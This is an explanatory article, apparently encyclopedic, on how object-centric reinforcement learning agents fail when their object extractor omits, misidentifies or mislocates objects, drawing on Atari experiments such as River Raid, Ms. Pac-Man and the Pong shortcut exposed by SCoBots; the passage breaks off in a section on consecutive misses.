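# Missed and misidentified objects in object-centric reinforcement learning: failures and safeguards

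## How an agent that sees only objects can lose information

Object-centric reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act from a description of its surroundings as separate objects, each with properties such as type, position and speed. Most other agents that learn from vision use the raw image. Researchers have tried the object-centric approach on video games, simulated robots and table football. Much of its appeal is that the description is far smaller than the image, but the agent receives nothing else. If an object is missing from the description, the agent cannot react to it, however well it has learned.

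### The learning problem and the pipeline

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and reward. At each step it receives the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that measures how good the immediate result was. David Abel's thesis, *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), describes the standard formal model, the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a starting distribution, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history.

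A policy π is a rule that maps states to actions, possibly with some randomness. The agent looks for a policy with a high return, which is the total reward it collects in an episode. Many algorithms weight later rewards less and maximise r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … instead.

All this assumes that the agent receives the state. Usually it receives sensor data. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, noted that in many real tasks the learner knows the state only incompletely; the field calls such problems partially observable. An object-centric agent has an extra stage at which information can drop out:

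sensor data → object extractor → description → policy → action

The object extractor can be a detector that finds known types of object, a segmenter that divides the image into regions, or a network that learns to separate objects without labels. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical pipeline, in which a detector outputs a set of objects at every step. Each object has a type from a fixed vocabulary, a position and a velocity. In the paper's Atari games, velocity is the current position minus the position one step earlier. The policy network receives only these values, not the image itself.

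### One scene in three forms

Suppose, for example, that a small delivery cart is approaching a crossing. A pedestrian is walking toward the road from the right, a van is parked on the left, and a fallen branch lies across the lane. The engineers built the cart's extractor to look for three types of object: cart, pedestrian and vehicle.

An object list turns this scene into rows of explicit numbers and labels:

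| Type | Metres to the right | Metres ahead | Speed to the right (m/s) | Speed ahead (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Pedestrian | 4 | 9 | −1 | 0 |
| Vehicle | −3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The branch has no row, because no type fits it.

An object mask keeps the layout of the picture and removes what lies outside the objects. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff et al., 2025) compared several kinds of mask on Atari games. The simplest sets every pixel inside an object's bounding box to 1 and every other pixel to 0, so the crossing becomes a few white rectangles on black. Others keep the object's own pixels, colour each box by class, or give each class a separate black-and-white layer. All of these masks show the branch as black, the same as clear road.

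Slots are vectors that a network learns to fill without labels, each meant to hold one object. For the crossing, there might be six slots of 64 numbers each. Ideally, the pedestrian, the van and the branch each get their own slot, since no list of types limits what a slot can contain, but the branch may instead be blended into the slot for the road surface. An engineer cannot easily tell whether this has happened, because the numbers in a slot are not individually labelled as "position" or "type". The number of slots also matters. Brown and Berseth (2025), in *SegDAC*, criticise most object-centric approaches for relying on fixed-size slot representations, image reconstruction or auxiliary training objectives.

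### Why researchers use objects anyway

There are good reasons to discard the image and give an agent only a list of objects. An agent that receives "pedestrian, four metres to the right" does not have to learn which pixels belong together, so it should need less training data. It should also generalise better, because the list stays the same if a van is painted another colour. People can also inspect the agent's decisions. If a cart brakes, an engineer can look for the row in the list that caused it.

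There is evidence for these benefits, but it is less consistent than proponents suggest. Derstroff and colleagues trained agents on 13 Atari games and scored them on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human level. A transformer policy (a network that weighs every item in a set against the others) scored 0.54 when it received object lists in ordinary screen coordinates, while an agent that learned from pixels scored 0.69. The same transformer reached 1.10 when all positions were given relative to the player's character, so clean object data beat pixels only with relative coordinates. On modified versions of the games, the relative-coordinate agent lost 4% of its performance, the pixel agent 7% and the screen-coordinate agent 30%. But the pixel agent lost 88% when the researchers only shifted the picture.

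Slots have a similarly mixed record. *An Investigation into Pre-Training Object-Centric Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Yoon, Wu and colleagues, 2023) found that slots had a clear advantage when the agent had to compare objects to find the odd one out. On tasks such as reaching or pushing a particular object, slots did about as well as other encoders or worse. *Is an object-centric representation beneficial for robotic manipulation?* (Chapin, Dellandrea and Chen, 2025) reports that in simulated robot manipulation, whole-image representations tended to fail in complex scenes and an object-centric method did better.

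Much of this evidence comes from conditions that make objects easy to extract. Derstroff and colleagues read the object states out of the game's memory, using software that Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues introduced in *OCAtari* (2023). Yoon and colleagues made their two-dimensional scenes deliberately simple so that the slot encoders could separate the objects. These choices make sense for testing whether objects help a policy to learn, but they provide little evidence about what the policy does when the objects are wrong. An engineer who checks every row in the object list can also fail to notice that an object is missing from it.

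### Seven ways for the description to be wrong

| Error | What it means | At the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | An object that matters is absent | The branch has no row |
| False object | The description contains something that is not there | A shadow becomes a pedestrian |
| Misidentification | The object has the wrong type, extent or identity | The pedestrian becomes a vehicle |
| Identity switch | One continuing object becomes a new one, or two objects swap | Two pedestrians pass and trade rows |
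| Wrong position | The object is present but in the wrong place | The pedestrian appears two metres too far away |
| Missing property | The object is right but lacks a relevant detail | Nothing indicates that the van's door is opening |
| Condition that is not an object | Something relevant has no boundary to detect | Ice covers the road |

An agent can miss an object for several reasons. The object's type may be missing from the vocabulary, as with the branch, or the detector may fail on a given frame. The agent may also accept only a limited number of objects. One of the policies that Derstroff and colleagues tested in a game of tag accepts at most nine (one player, one target, two landmarks and five distractors), so they could not evaluate it with more. Objects such as pedestrians also appear and disappear over time. According to *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement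 Learning* (2025), most agents that learn a predictive model of objects are not designed to handle either change.

Some errors spread to other values that the system calculates. If two pedestrians stand three metres apart and the extractor swaps their identities between one frame and the next, both positions are still correct. But if the system calculates velocity by subtracting each object's last position from its present one, both people appear to have jumped three metres in a single step, in opposite directions. Relative coordinates carry a similar risk. The method of Derstroff and colleagues subtracts the position of one chosen object, the anchor, from the position of every other object, so a two-metre error in the anchor's position puts every other object's relative position out by two metres. The method also assumes that the anchor always exists and that the system can always locate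 it.

Missing properties and conditions without a boundary are harder to handle, because a better detector does not fix them. Blüml and colleagues mention the colour of the ghosts in *Ms. Pac-Man*, which a plain black-and-white mask discards even when every box is perfect. Ice on a road is harder still, because it has no clear boundary to draw a box around. It also counts as an omission in the broad sense, since the representation lacks a condition that matters to the task. Engineers have to decide in advance to include road grip in the description.

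How common these errors are depends on the setting. Atari sprites are easy to find, but *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) reports that most leading unsupervised methods still struggle to separate complex, realistic images into distinct objects. The paper calls this a major barrier to deploying its own algorithm in arbitrary real environments.

### The argument from merged states

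All seven errors can do harm by the same route, and it takes only a few lines to state. Write φ for the encoder, meaning everything between the true state and the description, so that φ(s) is what the policy receives when the world is in state s. Suppose that two states produce the same description:

φ(s₁) = φ(s₂) = d

Suppose also that no action is best in both s₁ and s₂. A memoryless policy chooses its action from the current description alone. Its input is d in both states, so it chooses the same way in both and must be wrong in at least one. For the cart, s₁ is the crossing with a clear lane and s₂ is the same crossing with the branch.

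Choosing actions at random does not solve this problem. If the policy picks the right action for s₁ with probability p, it can pick the right action for s₂ with probability at most 1 − p. Randomness can help in some partially observable problems, and Singh and colleagues included random policies in their learning framework for that reason. For example, a robot that cannot tell two corridors apart may get stuck forever if it always turns left, but may eventually escape if it tosses a coin. However, the robot must be able to try again, and a cart that has hit the branch cannot.

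The purpose of abstraction is to merge states, so merging is not in itself a mistake. In an example from Abel's thesis, an agent is in a wide, empty hallway with the exit at the far end. It can ignore its sideways position because the best move is the same across the hallway's width. The thesis also lists conditions under which merging does no harm. One is that the merged states share a best action and that this action has the same value in each.

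If an agent merges states in which the long-run value of every action differs by at most ε, it loses at most 2εR_max/(1 − γ)², where R_max is the largest possible reward and γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0.99, this bound is 20,000 × ε × R_max, so the guarantee is useful only when ε is tiny, and ε is very large when the agent merges a clear road with a blocked one.

The thesis calls this shortfall the value loss, meaning the difference in return between the best policy that uses the true state and the best policy that uses only the description. More training cannot close this gap because, as the thesis points out, an agent cannot learn a policy that it cannot represent.

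An agent can sometimes use memory to recover the lost information. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a small example in which two states, 2a and 2b, share one description, although 2a leads to state 3 and 2b leads to state 4. The description alone doesn't predict the next state, which depends on earlier actions, but an agent that remembers those actions can tell 2a and 2b apart. More generally, Abel notes that it is usually possible to restore the Markov property by including the last k steps in the state. However, *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies* (Williams and Singh, 1998) describes methods that use memory to estimate the hidden state as "notoriously expensive".

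Memory can help the cart with an object that was listed earlier. If a pedestrian walks behind the van and drops out of the list, the history still includes a row from two seconds ago for a pedestrian heading toward the road. This history differs from that of an empty crossing, so a policy with memory can slow down. Memory alone doesn't help with the branch, which never had a row, because the cart's whole record of descriptions, actions and rewards up to that moment is identical to its record on a clear road. The exception is when there is indirect evidence. If vehicles ahead swerve around the branch and the extractor reports the vehicles, the agent can learn from their movement. An identity switch can make memory less useful by corrupting the stored history.

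### A rare obstacle and a clean test

This can get past both training and testing. Suppose each crossing independently has a 0.05% chance of containing an obstacle that the extractor cannot represent. Driving on earns 1 if the road is clear and −1000 if it is not. Slowing down earns 0.2 either way.

| Behaviour | Clear road (99.95%) | Obstacle (0.05%) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always drive on | 1 | −1000 | 0.4995 |
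| Always slow down | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Drive on if clear, slow down if not | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9996 |

The first average is 0.9995 × 1 + 0.0005 × (−1000) = 0.4995. Only an agent with full information can follow the third row. An agent that cannot tell the two cases apart has to choose between the first two rows, and driving on has the higher average. So even with a perfect learning algorithm, the cart will learn to drive into the obstacle every time there is one. The training data could contain hundreds of such collisions without changing this. Slowing down is better only when obstacles occur in more than about 0.08% of crossings.

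Suppose the engineers test the cart on 1,000 crossings. The chance that none of them contains an obstacle is 0.9995 to the power of 1,000, or about 61%. If none does, the cart scores a perfect average of 1, as would an agent with full information. The engineers would need about 6,000 crossings to have a 95% chance of meeting at least one obstacle.

The remaining 39% of tests reveal the problem, because a single collision lowers the average over 1,000 crossings to roughly zero, and somebody will ask why. But this can happen only if the test world contains branches. If the simulator contains only carts, pedestrians and vehicles, the test can run for a million crossings without a failure. The perfect-perception assumption, the practice of training or testing a policy on true object states from the simulator, can also hide the problem. The simulator might include the branch but supply the policy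 with a clean row for it, which the real extractor would never do.

The agent's own signals are no better at revealing the branch. Many agents estimate the return they expect, but this cart's estimate for driving on will settle near 0.4995 whether or not there is a branch ahead, because the cart calculates it from the same description either way. Its confidence in the action will also be the same, as will the output of any alarm that takes only the description as input.

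This failure is silent, meaning that the agent acts wrongly while neither its own signals nor its usual test scores show that anything is missing. People quickly notice many other perception errors. If the extractor keeps detecting pedestrians who aren't there, for example, the cart keeps braking on an empty road, and its score falls from 1 to 0.2 each time. Missing rare objects is more dangerous, partly because it doesn't lower the score on ordinary days.

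The same arithmetic gives some idea of what a repair is worth. An extractor that caught nine obstacles in ten, with no false alarms, would raise the average to about 0.95. If it also raised a false alarm at one clear crossing in a hundred, that would cost only 0.008. With these rewards it is well worth accepting some needless braking in exchange for fewer misses. (The rewards are invented, of course, and a cart that brakes for no reason in heavy traffic creates dangers that this example ignores.)

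### The warning in the 2025 paper

In their 2025 paper, Blüml and colleagues mostly argue for abstraction, saying that agents do better without distracting backgrounds. But in the broader impact statement, they note that the approach depends on accurate extraction, which may introduce biases "if objects are misidentified or omitted". They also warn of unexpected failures in changing environments "if critical task information is lost during abstraction".

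An extractor can make a mistake, or it can work as designed and still leave out something the task needs. The merged-state argument applies to both cases, since the policy receives the same d in either one. The paper's experiments cover the second case, in Atari games where the masks remove scenery. They did not measure the effects of false or missing detections, so the paper's statement about those is a reasonable caution and not a finding. Blüml and colleagues think careful design and evaluation can reduce the risks, and they suggest more flexible abstraction and filtering that adapts to the situation.

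One such design combines the raw pixels with layers that mark the detected objects. *Do Object Channels Improve Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), by Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, reports better robustness and sample efficiency with this design than with pixels alone. In the cart example, the policy would still receive the branch as a patch of brown pixels, so the two states would no longer be merged. The agent would still have to learn what brown pixels in the lane mean from an event that occurs once in 2,000 crossings.

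How faulty detection affects agents is still largely an open question in this line of work. In October 2026, Derstroff and colleagues, some of whom also wrote the 2025 statement, listed their assumption of a perfect object extractor as a limitation and wrote that the field should study the influence of detection quality in general.

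## Atari agents that lose the scenery or lean on the wrong object

Software can supply almost perfect object detections for Atari games, so anything missing from an agent's input is missing because of a design choice. In *River Raid*, agents that could not see the riverbanks scored as well as agents that could, until researchers straightened the river. In *Pong*, agents had the ball in their input but learned to ignore it.

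### How OCCAM edits the picture

Blüml and colleagues proposed OCCAM (object-centric attention via masking) in 2025. It edits each frame by a fixed rule, with no learned parts, before the agent receives it. *OCAtari* supplies a box and a class for every object on its list for that game. OCCAM then applies one of four masks: the object mask keeps the objects' own pixels, the binary mask shows objects as white boxes, the class mask gives each class its own shade, and the planes put each class in its own layer.

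The network receives the last four edited frames together, so it can work out how things are moving.

For comparison, the researchers also trained agents on what they call a semantic vector, an object list built from the detections in the last two frames.

All the agents learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. For each of 12 games and each kind of input, the researchers trained three agents from different random seeds, on 40 million frames of the original game. They tested each agent on 10 episodes of the original and 10 of each modified version, with no further training. The modified versions came from HackAtari, software that changes the colours, layout or rules of Atari games. The scores are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results, with 95% intervals. With only three agents per game and kind of input, the intervals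 may understate how much a fourth agent could differ.

Blüml and colleagues published this work in 2026 under a new title. That version focuses mostly on planes, which they call object channels. The game-by-game scores below come from the 2025 preprint.

### River Raid without the river

In *River Raid* the player flies a jet up a river, steering sideways and shooting targets for points. Hitting the bank destroys the jet. The river doesn't get a box, so land and water are both black in the masks.

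| Input | Original river | Straight river | Share kept | Original river, new colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 7,849 (7,434–8,181) | 6,689 (5,086–7,879) | 85% | 393 |
| Object mask | 7,939 (7,780–8,068) | 2,904 (2,750–3,179) | 37% | 7,674 |
| Binary mask | 8,077 (7,872–8,351) | 2,705 (2,690–2,724) | 33% | 8,179 |
| Class mask | 8,160 (7,998–8,274) | 2,833 (2,680–3,080) | 35% | 8,164 |
| Planes | 7,954 (7,841–8,188) | 2,932 (2,761–3,172) | 37% | 7,995 |
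| Semantic vector | 3,934 (3,554–4,273) | 3,063 (2,952–3,162) | 78% | 3,583 |

On the original river, the masked agents score at least as well as the pixel agents, with no sign in the scores that they are missing anything. They also cope far better with new colours, which is the kind of problem the masks were meant to solve. One new colour scheme cut the pixel agents to 5% of their score but barely affected the masked agents. But when HackAtari replaced the winding river with a straight one of constant width, the masked agents lost about 5,000 points.

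Blüml and colleagues think the agents learned the river's course by playing. If the course repeats from game to game, a particular group of ships and helicopters marks a particular bend, so an agent can learn to steer left when it reaches that group, without seeing the bank. On a straight river, the same habit would steer the jet into the bank.

Another possible explanation is that straightening the river is also a distribution shift, meaning a difference between the conditions of training and those of use. The targets probably appear in arrangements that were not in the network's training, and a network can respond badly to unfamiliar input even when nothing important is missing from it. Something similar happened in *Freeway*, where a chicken has to cross a busy road. One HackAtari variant parks all the cars at the edge of the screen, which makes the crossing trivial. The chicken and the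 cars all have boxes, so the masks leave out nothing important, yet the object-mask agents fell from 33 points to 0. The pixel agents also fell, from 32 to 7. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse and Blüml, 2025) gives the empty road as an example of how agents fail at simple tasks.

So a collapse on a modified game does not prove that the agent lacked information. Better evidence comes from the pixel agents, which could see the river and kept 85% of their score on the same new course. Blüml and colleagues also ran the tests with "sticky" actions, where the game randomly repeats the agent's previous action a quarter of the time. In those runs the pixel agents scored slightly higher on the straight river (8,104) than on the original (7,888), while the object-mask agents still scored only 2,909. Pixel agents trained with an older algorithm,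 DQN, improved from 8,987 to 13,066 without sticky actions. If anything, a straight river seems easier for an agent that can see it.

All five kinds of input without a river finished between 2,705 and 3,063, even though the semantic vector had started from half the score of the others. Its 78% in the table is therefore no sign of robustness. The similar final scores would be expected if all these agents ran into the same limit, but unfamiliar target positions could produce a similar pattern, since all five inputs contain the same targets.

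The missing river looks like the main cause, and memorisation plausibly explains how the agents had managed without it. But the experiment does not fully separate the effect of the missing river from that of unfamiliarity, and the two suggest different repairs. If unfamiliarity is the problem, training the masked agents on many different rivers should be enough. If the missing river is the problem, that would help much less, because the agent would still have to guess where the banks are from the few ships in view. It would need a layer that marks the water.

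### Ms. Pac-Man without the maze

The results for *Ms. Pac-Man* seem at first to show the opposite. The player runs through a maze, eating dots and avoiding ghosts. The object masks remove the maze walls, yet agents using them scored 5,880, compared with 3,174 for the pixel agents. The agents with planes scored 7,188. Blüml and colleagues conclude that explicitly encoding the structure is not always necessary for effective learning.

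That is true of the first maze, the only one covered by this comparison. HackAtari can also start the game on a later level with a different maze that no agent had reached in training. On the second level, scores fell from 7,188 to 264 for the agents with planes, from 5,880 to 435 for the object-mask agents and from 3,174 to 168 for the pixel agents. Across the second, third and fourth levels, the best score with any kind of input was 664.

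The masked agents did not need to see the maze as long as it stayed the same. Unlike in *River Raid*, the pixel agents also failed, so seeing the walls did not teach them to handle new ones. Putting the maze back into the input would therefore not be enough by itself, and the agents would probably also need to train on a variety of mazes.

Removing the maze helped on the first level of *Ms. Pac-Man*, but removing the river did not help in the other game. One plausible reason is that hitting a wall only stops the player, while hitting the riverbank destroys the jet. The masks also make the ghosts and dots stand out, which may help the *Ms. Pac-Man* agent more than seeing the walls would.

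### The shortcut in Pong

In *Pong*, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles, and the first to reach 21 points wins. Researchers score an agent by its margin, from +21 for a perfect win to −21 for a complete loss. The computer opponent just moves its paddle to follow the height of the ball, with a small delay.

A Pong agent can decide where to put its paddle by watching the ball or by copying the opponent. In ordinary play, both work and earn the same reward. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had a random agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded the positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle every 10 frames. They found a correlation of 99.6% between the two vertical positions. They also point out that the ball flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle the more dependable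 cue.

Researchers call this shortcut learning, where an agent relies on a feature that happens to correlate with the right one. Unlike in the *River Raid* failure, the object list contains all the information the agent needs, including a row with the ball's correct position. The policy learned to use the wrong row, so a better extractor would not help.

The usual checks, scores and importance maps, did not reveal that the agents depended on seeing the opponent. In the experiments of Delfosse and colleagues, ordinary convolutional agents, which learn from pixels, averaged 16.4, above the human reference score of 14.6. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that influence an agent's choice, highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would hope for a good player. But when the researchers made the opponent invisible, while it went on playing as before, the agents dropped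 to the level of random play. The maps had correctly marked the ball as having some influence, but they could not show how the agents used it.

### How SCoBots exposed the shortcut

The researchers found the problem with a type of agent they had designed to be readable, the Successive Concept Bottleneck Agent, or SCoBot. The idea comes from image classification, where a concept bottleneck model first describes a picture in terms a person can understand and then classifies it from that description alone. A SCoBot does this in stages:

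s → Ω → Γ → a

Here, s is the recent frames and Ω is the object list, which gives each object's class, present and previous positions, size and colour. Fixed formulas calculate the relations Γ from this list. These include the horizontal and vertical distance between two objects, an object's speed, and the point where its path will meet another object. The last stage picks the action a from these relations.

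For that last stage, the researchers first train a small neural network with PPO. They then use the VIPER algorithm to copy its behaviour into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the numbers in Γ. A person can follow these questions for any moment of play. In *Skiing*, for instance, the tree selected going right because the signed horizontal distance between the skier and the left flag was more than 15 pixels, which is a sensible reason.

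The tree for *Pong* was less reassuring because it based its choice on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The researchers looked closely at the opponent only after seeing this, and noticed that it follows the ball. They trained three SCoBots per game on 20 million frames. Except in one experiment with deliberately noisy detections, they took the objects from OCAtari, so the shortcut appeared even with nearly perfect perception.

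The SCoBot's readable policy made it possible to find the cause of the failure. The SCoBot had learned the same bad habit as the pixel agents, with an average score of 17.2, and also fell to random level when the opponent disappeared. A readable policy does not prevent an agent from learning a shortcut, and it helps only if someone reads it and knows the game well enough to find the reasoning odd.

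### Repair by removing the opponent

The researchers fixed this by deleting the opponent from the object list and retraining, which they call concept pruning. The new agents scored 17.5 (standard deviation 1.8) on normal *Pong*, about the same as the earlier agents' 17.2 (1.9), and could also play against the invisible opponent.

This second result is in one sense automatic, because an agent that never receives the opponent's position gets the same kind of input whether or not the opponent is visible. The experiment also showed that an agent can play well without that information, by returning steep shots that the opponent finds difficult to reach.

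Removing the opponent from the agent's object list fixed the failure in *Pong*, even though leaving something out had caused the failure in *River Raid*. Before removing an object, a designer has to know whether a good policy for that game needs it. The researchers could safely remove the opponent because they understood *Pong* very well. Against a cleverer opponent, a player might well want to aim for the side the other paddle has left open, and an agent with no opponent in its list could never learn to do this.

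### Does the repair need an object list?

Delfosse and colleagues argue that their result supports building agents whose reasoning is transparent at the level of concepts. Blüml and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, argue in the 2025 OCCAM paper that structured abstraction can make agents more robust without explicit symbols. They tested their agents against a lazy opponent, which stands still after hitting the ball until the player returns it. The opponent's paddle therefore stops indicating the ball's position just when the agent has to get ready. All six kinds of agent scored a perfect 21 against the normal opponent when actions were not sticky.

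| Input | Lazy opponent | Lazy opponent, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | −4 (−11 to 0) | −7 (−10 to −4) |
| Object mask | 20 (20 to 20) | 12 (10 to 15) |
| Binary mask | 11 (−2 to 20) | 12 (5 to 16) |
| Class mask | 8 (3 to 14) | 3 (−4 to 9) |
| Planes | 12 (−1 to 20) | 17 (16 to 18) |
| Semantic vector | −21 (−21 to −21) | −19 (−21 to −16) |

The agent given an object mask, a picture of the objects, kept winning with a score of 20, while the agent given a semantic vector, a list of the same objects, lost every point and scored −21. The contrast looks decisive, since both inputs contain the opponent and nobody pruned either one. It supports the claim that an agent can avoid the shortcut without a list or an expert to edit it.

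The other rows weaken the claim considerably. Masks that differ only in how they fill the boxes gave much worse results, and the wide intervals for the binary mask and the planes suggest that some agents learned the shortcut while others avoided it. The object mask's interval of 20 to 20 probably reflects near-identical games, since the test had no randomness. With sticky actions, its score drops to 12 and the planes score highest.

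The learning algorithm matters too. Without sticky actions, a pixel agent trained with C51 scored 18 against the lazy opponent, while the PPO agent scored −4 from the same kind of picture. So an image of the objects makes the shortcut less likely but doesn't rule it out, and there is no obvious way to tell in advance which training run will learn it.

The two papers also address partly different problems. OCCAM's object masks make some agents more robust, which shows that the repair can sometimes work without symbols, but they don't reveal what a particular agent relies on. An engineer can read a SCoBot's tree to see which object to remove. SCoBots also have the better record of finding shortcuts nobody suspected, since a tree first led researchers to this one. OCCAM still needs object extraction, because its masks depend on the same game-specific software that reads positions from memory.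 It skips only the step of turning them into a list of numbers.

### How much detail to keep

Each step from pixels towards a list of objects removes information that could mislead the agent, but also information it might need. Blüml and colleagues found that planes generally performed best, though no masking strategy was best everywhere. Blüml, Dillies and colleagues wrote on a conference poster that abstraction alone is not enough, because agents remain vulnerable to changes in game mechanics.

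Adding class information can also hurt performance. In *Amidar*, the player must visit every part of a grid while avoiding enemies. When HackAtari redrew the enemy warriors as pigs without changing the rules, the scores of the agents with planes fell from 526 to 108, while those of the binary-mask agents, which never receive class information, went from 520 to 531. The agents with planes probably failed because the pigs appeared on a different layer from the warriors, one that had been empty throughout training. If so, their input still contained every enemy at the right position, and only the label had changed. However, the class-mask agents were unharmed, so this explanation may be incomplete.

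The semantic vector has the opposite problem. In *Breakout* it scored 49, against 290 for pixels. Blüml and colleagues attribute such results to excessive compression, which makes it hard for the agent to model spatial relations between objects. Much of the trouble may come from how the list expresses positions, since the relative coordinates of Derstroff and colleagues helped a simple network as well as their transformer. The simple network's score rose from 0.62 to 0.77, and its loss on the HackAtari variants shrank from 62% to 7%. Changing the coordinates can't add a river or a maze that the list leaves out, though. Delfosse and colleagues say that a game like *Ms. Pac-Man* needs further kinds of information, and they leave mazes and platforms to future work.

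Designers can also add objects to an agent's input without removing anything. *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) added object channels to four existing algorithms and tested them on five games, including *River Raid* and *Ms. Pac-Man*. In the 2026 version, Blüml and colleagues recommend the same approach, combining raw pixels with object channels. In *River Raid*, this would let the agent see the banks again. But it would also restore the colours, and an agent that relied on them could fail like the pixel agents that scored 393 after the colours changed. A separate layer for the water would avoid this, but someone would have to realise beforehand that the water matters.

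## Tests that delete or disturb detections on purpose

The agents in *River Raid* and *Pong* received almost perfect detections, so their failures don't show what happens when a detector misses something. To test this, researchers deliberately delete objects from an accurate list or shift their positions, then measure how far the agent's score falls.

These tests come in two designs, whose results are easy to confuse. In the first, the errors are present from the start of training, so the agent can adapt to them, perhaps by keeping further away from enemies or by relying on objects that the detector rarely misses. This design tests whether a detector with known flaws is good enough to learn with. In the second, the agent trains on clean detections and the errors appear only afterwards, which shows how a trained agent performs when its detector gets worse, for example because of fog or a dirty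 lens.

Results for the same kind of extractor can depend on whether agents train with it. Delfosse and colleagues note that an extractor trained without labels can replace the software that reads Atari objects from memory, but that scores drop if it is swapped in only at test time. Grandien and colleagues (2024) instead trained agents with such an extractor, which improved the agents' performance.

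### Misses and noise during training

Delfosse and colleagues used the first design to test SCoBots, the readable agents that exposed the *Pong* shortcut, on nine Atari games. They added a 5% chance of misdetection and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3 pixels on each axis, so about two-thirds of the errors on an axis were smaller than 3 pixels. They based these values on the measured results of an existing Atari detector. The tested agents chose their actions with a small neural network that had not yet been converted to a decision tree.

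In every game except *Kangaroo*, they learned policies comparable to those of agents with clean detections. Delfosse and colleagues do not explain this exception, but their description of the game suggests a few possible reasons.

In *Kangaroo*, a mother kangaroo climbs through a building to rescue her joey. Agents tend to stay on the bottom floor punching monkeys because this earns more points, so the researchers added a reward for progress toward the joey. Their formula uses the kangaroo's height on the screen to determine her floor, then rewards her for moving left on some floors and right on others. If the formula used the noisy positions, an error near the edge of a floor could reverse the direction it rewarded. The formula also uses the change in position from one step to the next. The noise in that change would have a standard deviation of about 4.2 pixels (3 × √2), which could easily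 hide a small movement. However, the agents in *Skiing* also had an extra reward based on positions, and the noise did not noticeably affect them.

Another possibility is that a miss does more damage when the agent receives few objects. The *Kangaroo* agents received only the two closest objects of a class, so a miss could replace a nearby monkey with one further away. But the same limit applied in *Skiing*, so this explanation has the same weakness.

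The result may also be partly chance. Derstroff and colleagues trained five otherwise identical agents on *Kangaroo* with clean detections, and one scored 12,680 while another scored 1,800. Delfosse and colleagues had only three agents for each condition, so one unusual run could have changed their average a lot. To settle the question, researchers would need more runs, including some in which the agent receives noisy positions but the reward formula receives clean ones.

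### A weaker detector and broken objects

Zheng, Sharan and colleagues (2022) used both designs on DiffSES in *Symbolic Visual Reinforcement Learning*. DiffSES's policy is a set of formulas, one for each action. The researchers first train a neural network to play from pixels. They then evolve formulas that take objects' positions and velocities as input and imitate the network, and finally fine-tune the formulas in the game. SPACE, a network trained without labels, detects the objects, so the policy receives real detection errors even before the researchers add more.

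The researchers imitated a poor detector by saving copies of SPACE partway through its training on the game *Adventure Island 3* and retraining the policy on each copy's output.

| SPACE training completed | Average precision | Reward | Share of best reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41.7 | 1,091 | 34% |
| 50% | 68.2 | 2,271 | 70% |
| 80% | 77.9 | 2,681 | 82% |
| 100% | 85.5 | 3,250 | 100% |

Average precision is a standard detection score out of 100 that accounts for both missed and false objects. As Zheng and colleagues stress, the policy did not collapse with the 80% copy, but its reward fell faster than the precision. When precision was about half its best value, the reward was only a third of its best. These losses remained even after the policy was retrained for each detector. Training with errors helps an agent use what its detector still reports, but not the objects it misses.

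SPACE also misidentified objects in *Circus Charlie*, where the player rides a lion through burning rings. It split a ring into four pieces and separated Charlie from his lion. This did little harm because the learned formulas used one fixed piece and ignored the others. If the same piece of the ring appears every time, its position is as useful as that of the whole ring.

This probably worked because the error was consistent. If SPACE had begun splitting rings only after training, or had split them differently from frame to frame, the piece the formula needed might have been missing.

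### Dropping objects from a finished policy

For the second design, Zheng and colleagues tested a trained *Circus Charlie* policy with some of the detected objects deleted. They separated crucial objects (those Charlie mainly interacts with, such as the fire ring) from the rest.

| Chance of dropping crucial objects | Chance of dropping other objects | Reward | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 7,690 | 100% |
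| 0% | 100% | 7,690 | 100% |
| 30% | 100% | 4,200 | 55% |
| 50% | 100% | 3,500 | 46% |
| 90% | 100% | 900 | 12% |

The paper concludes that the algorithm fails only when crucial objects disappear with significant probability. This is generous, since the policy had already lost almost half its reward at 30%. No rates between 0% and 30% were tested, so the table doesn't show whether the 5% rate used for SCoBots would have been harmless here. The rewards in this test are best compared only with each other, because elsewhere the paper gives a reward of 3,549 for DiffSES in the same game, less than half the starting value here.

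The second row is the most useful for choosing a detector. The policy lost nothing when every unimportant object was removed, presumably because its formulas did not depend on them. An overall miss rate therefore cannot show whether a detector is good enough for the agent. A detector could miss most of the objects on the screen and still support perfect play, while one that missed only the rings, and only a third of the time, would make the agent play badly.

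The way a system represents a missing object also matters. DiffSES gives its formulas 16 objects and fills any empty places with zeros. But zero is also a valid coordinate, usually at the edge of the screen, so a missing ring and a motionless ring in the corner give a formula the same input. Zeros would be worse with relative coordinates, because they would place the missing object on top of the anchor. One fix is to add a number to each row that marks the object as present or absent, provided the policy is trained with it.

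### Ten misses in a row

If misses are independent across frames, a 5% miss rate is a mild test, because a missed object almost always reappears in the next frame. An agent that also receives recent positions loses almost no information.

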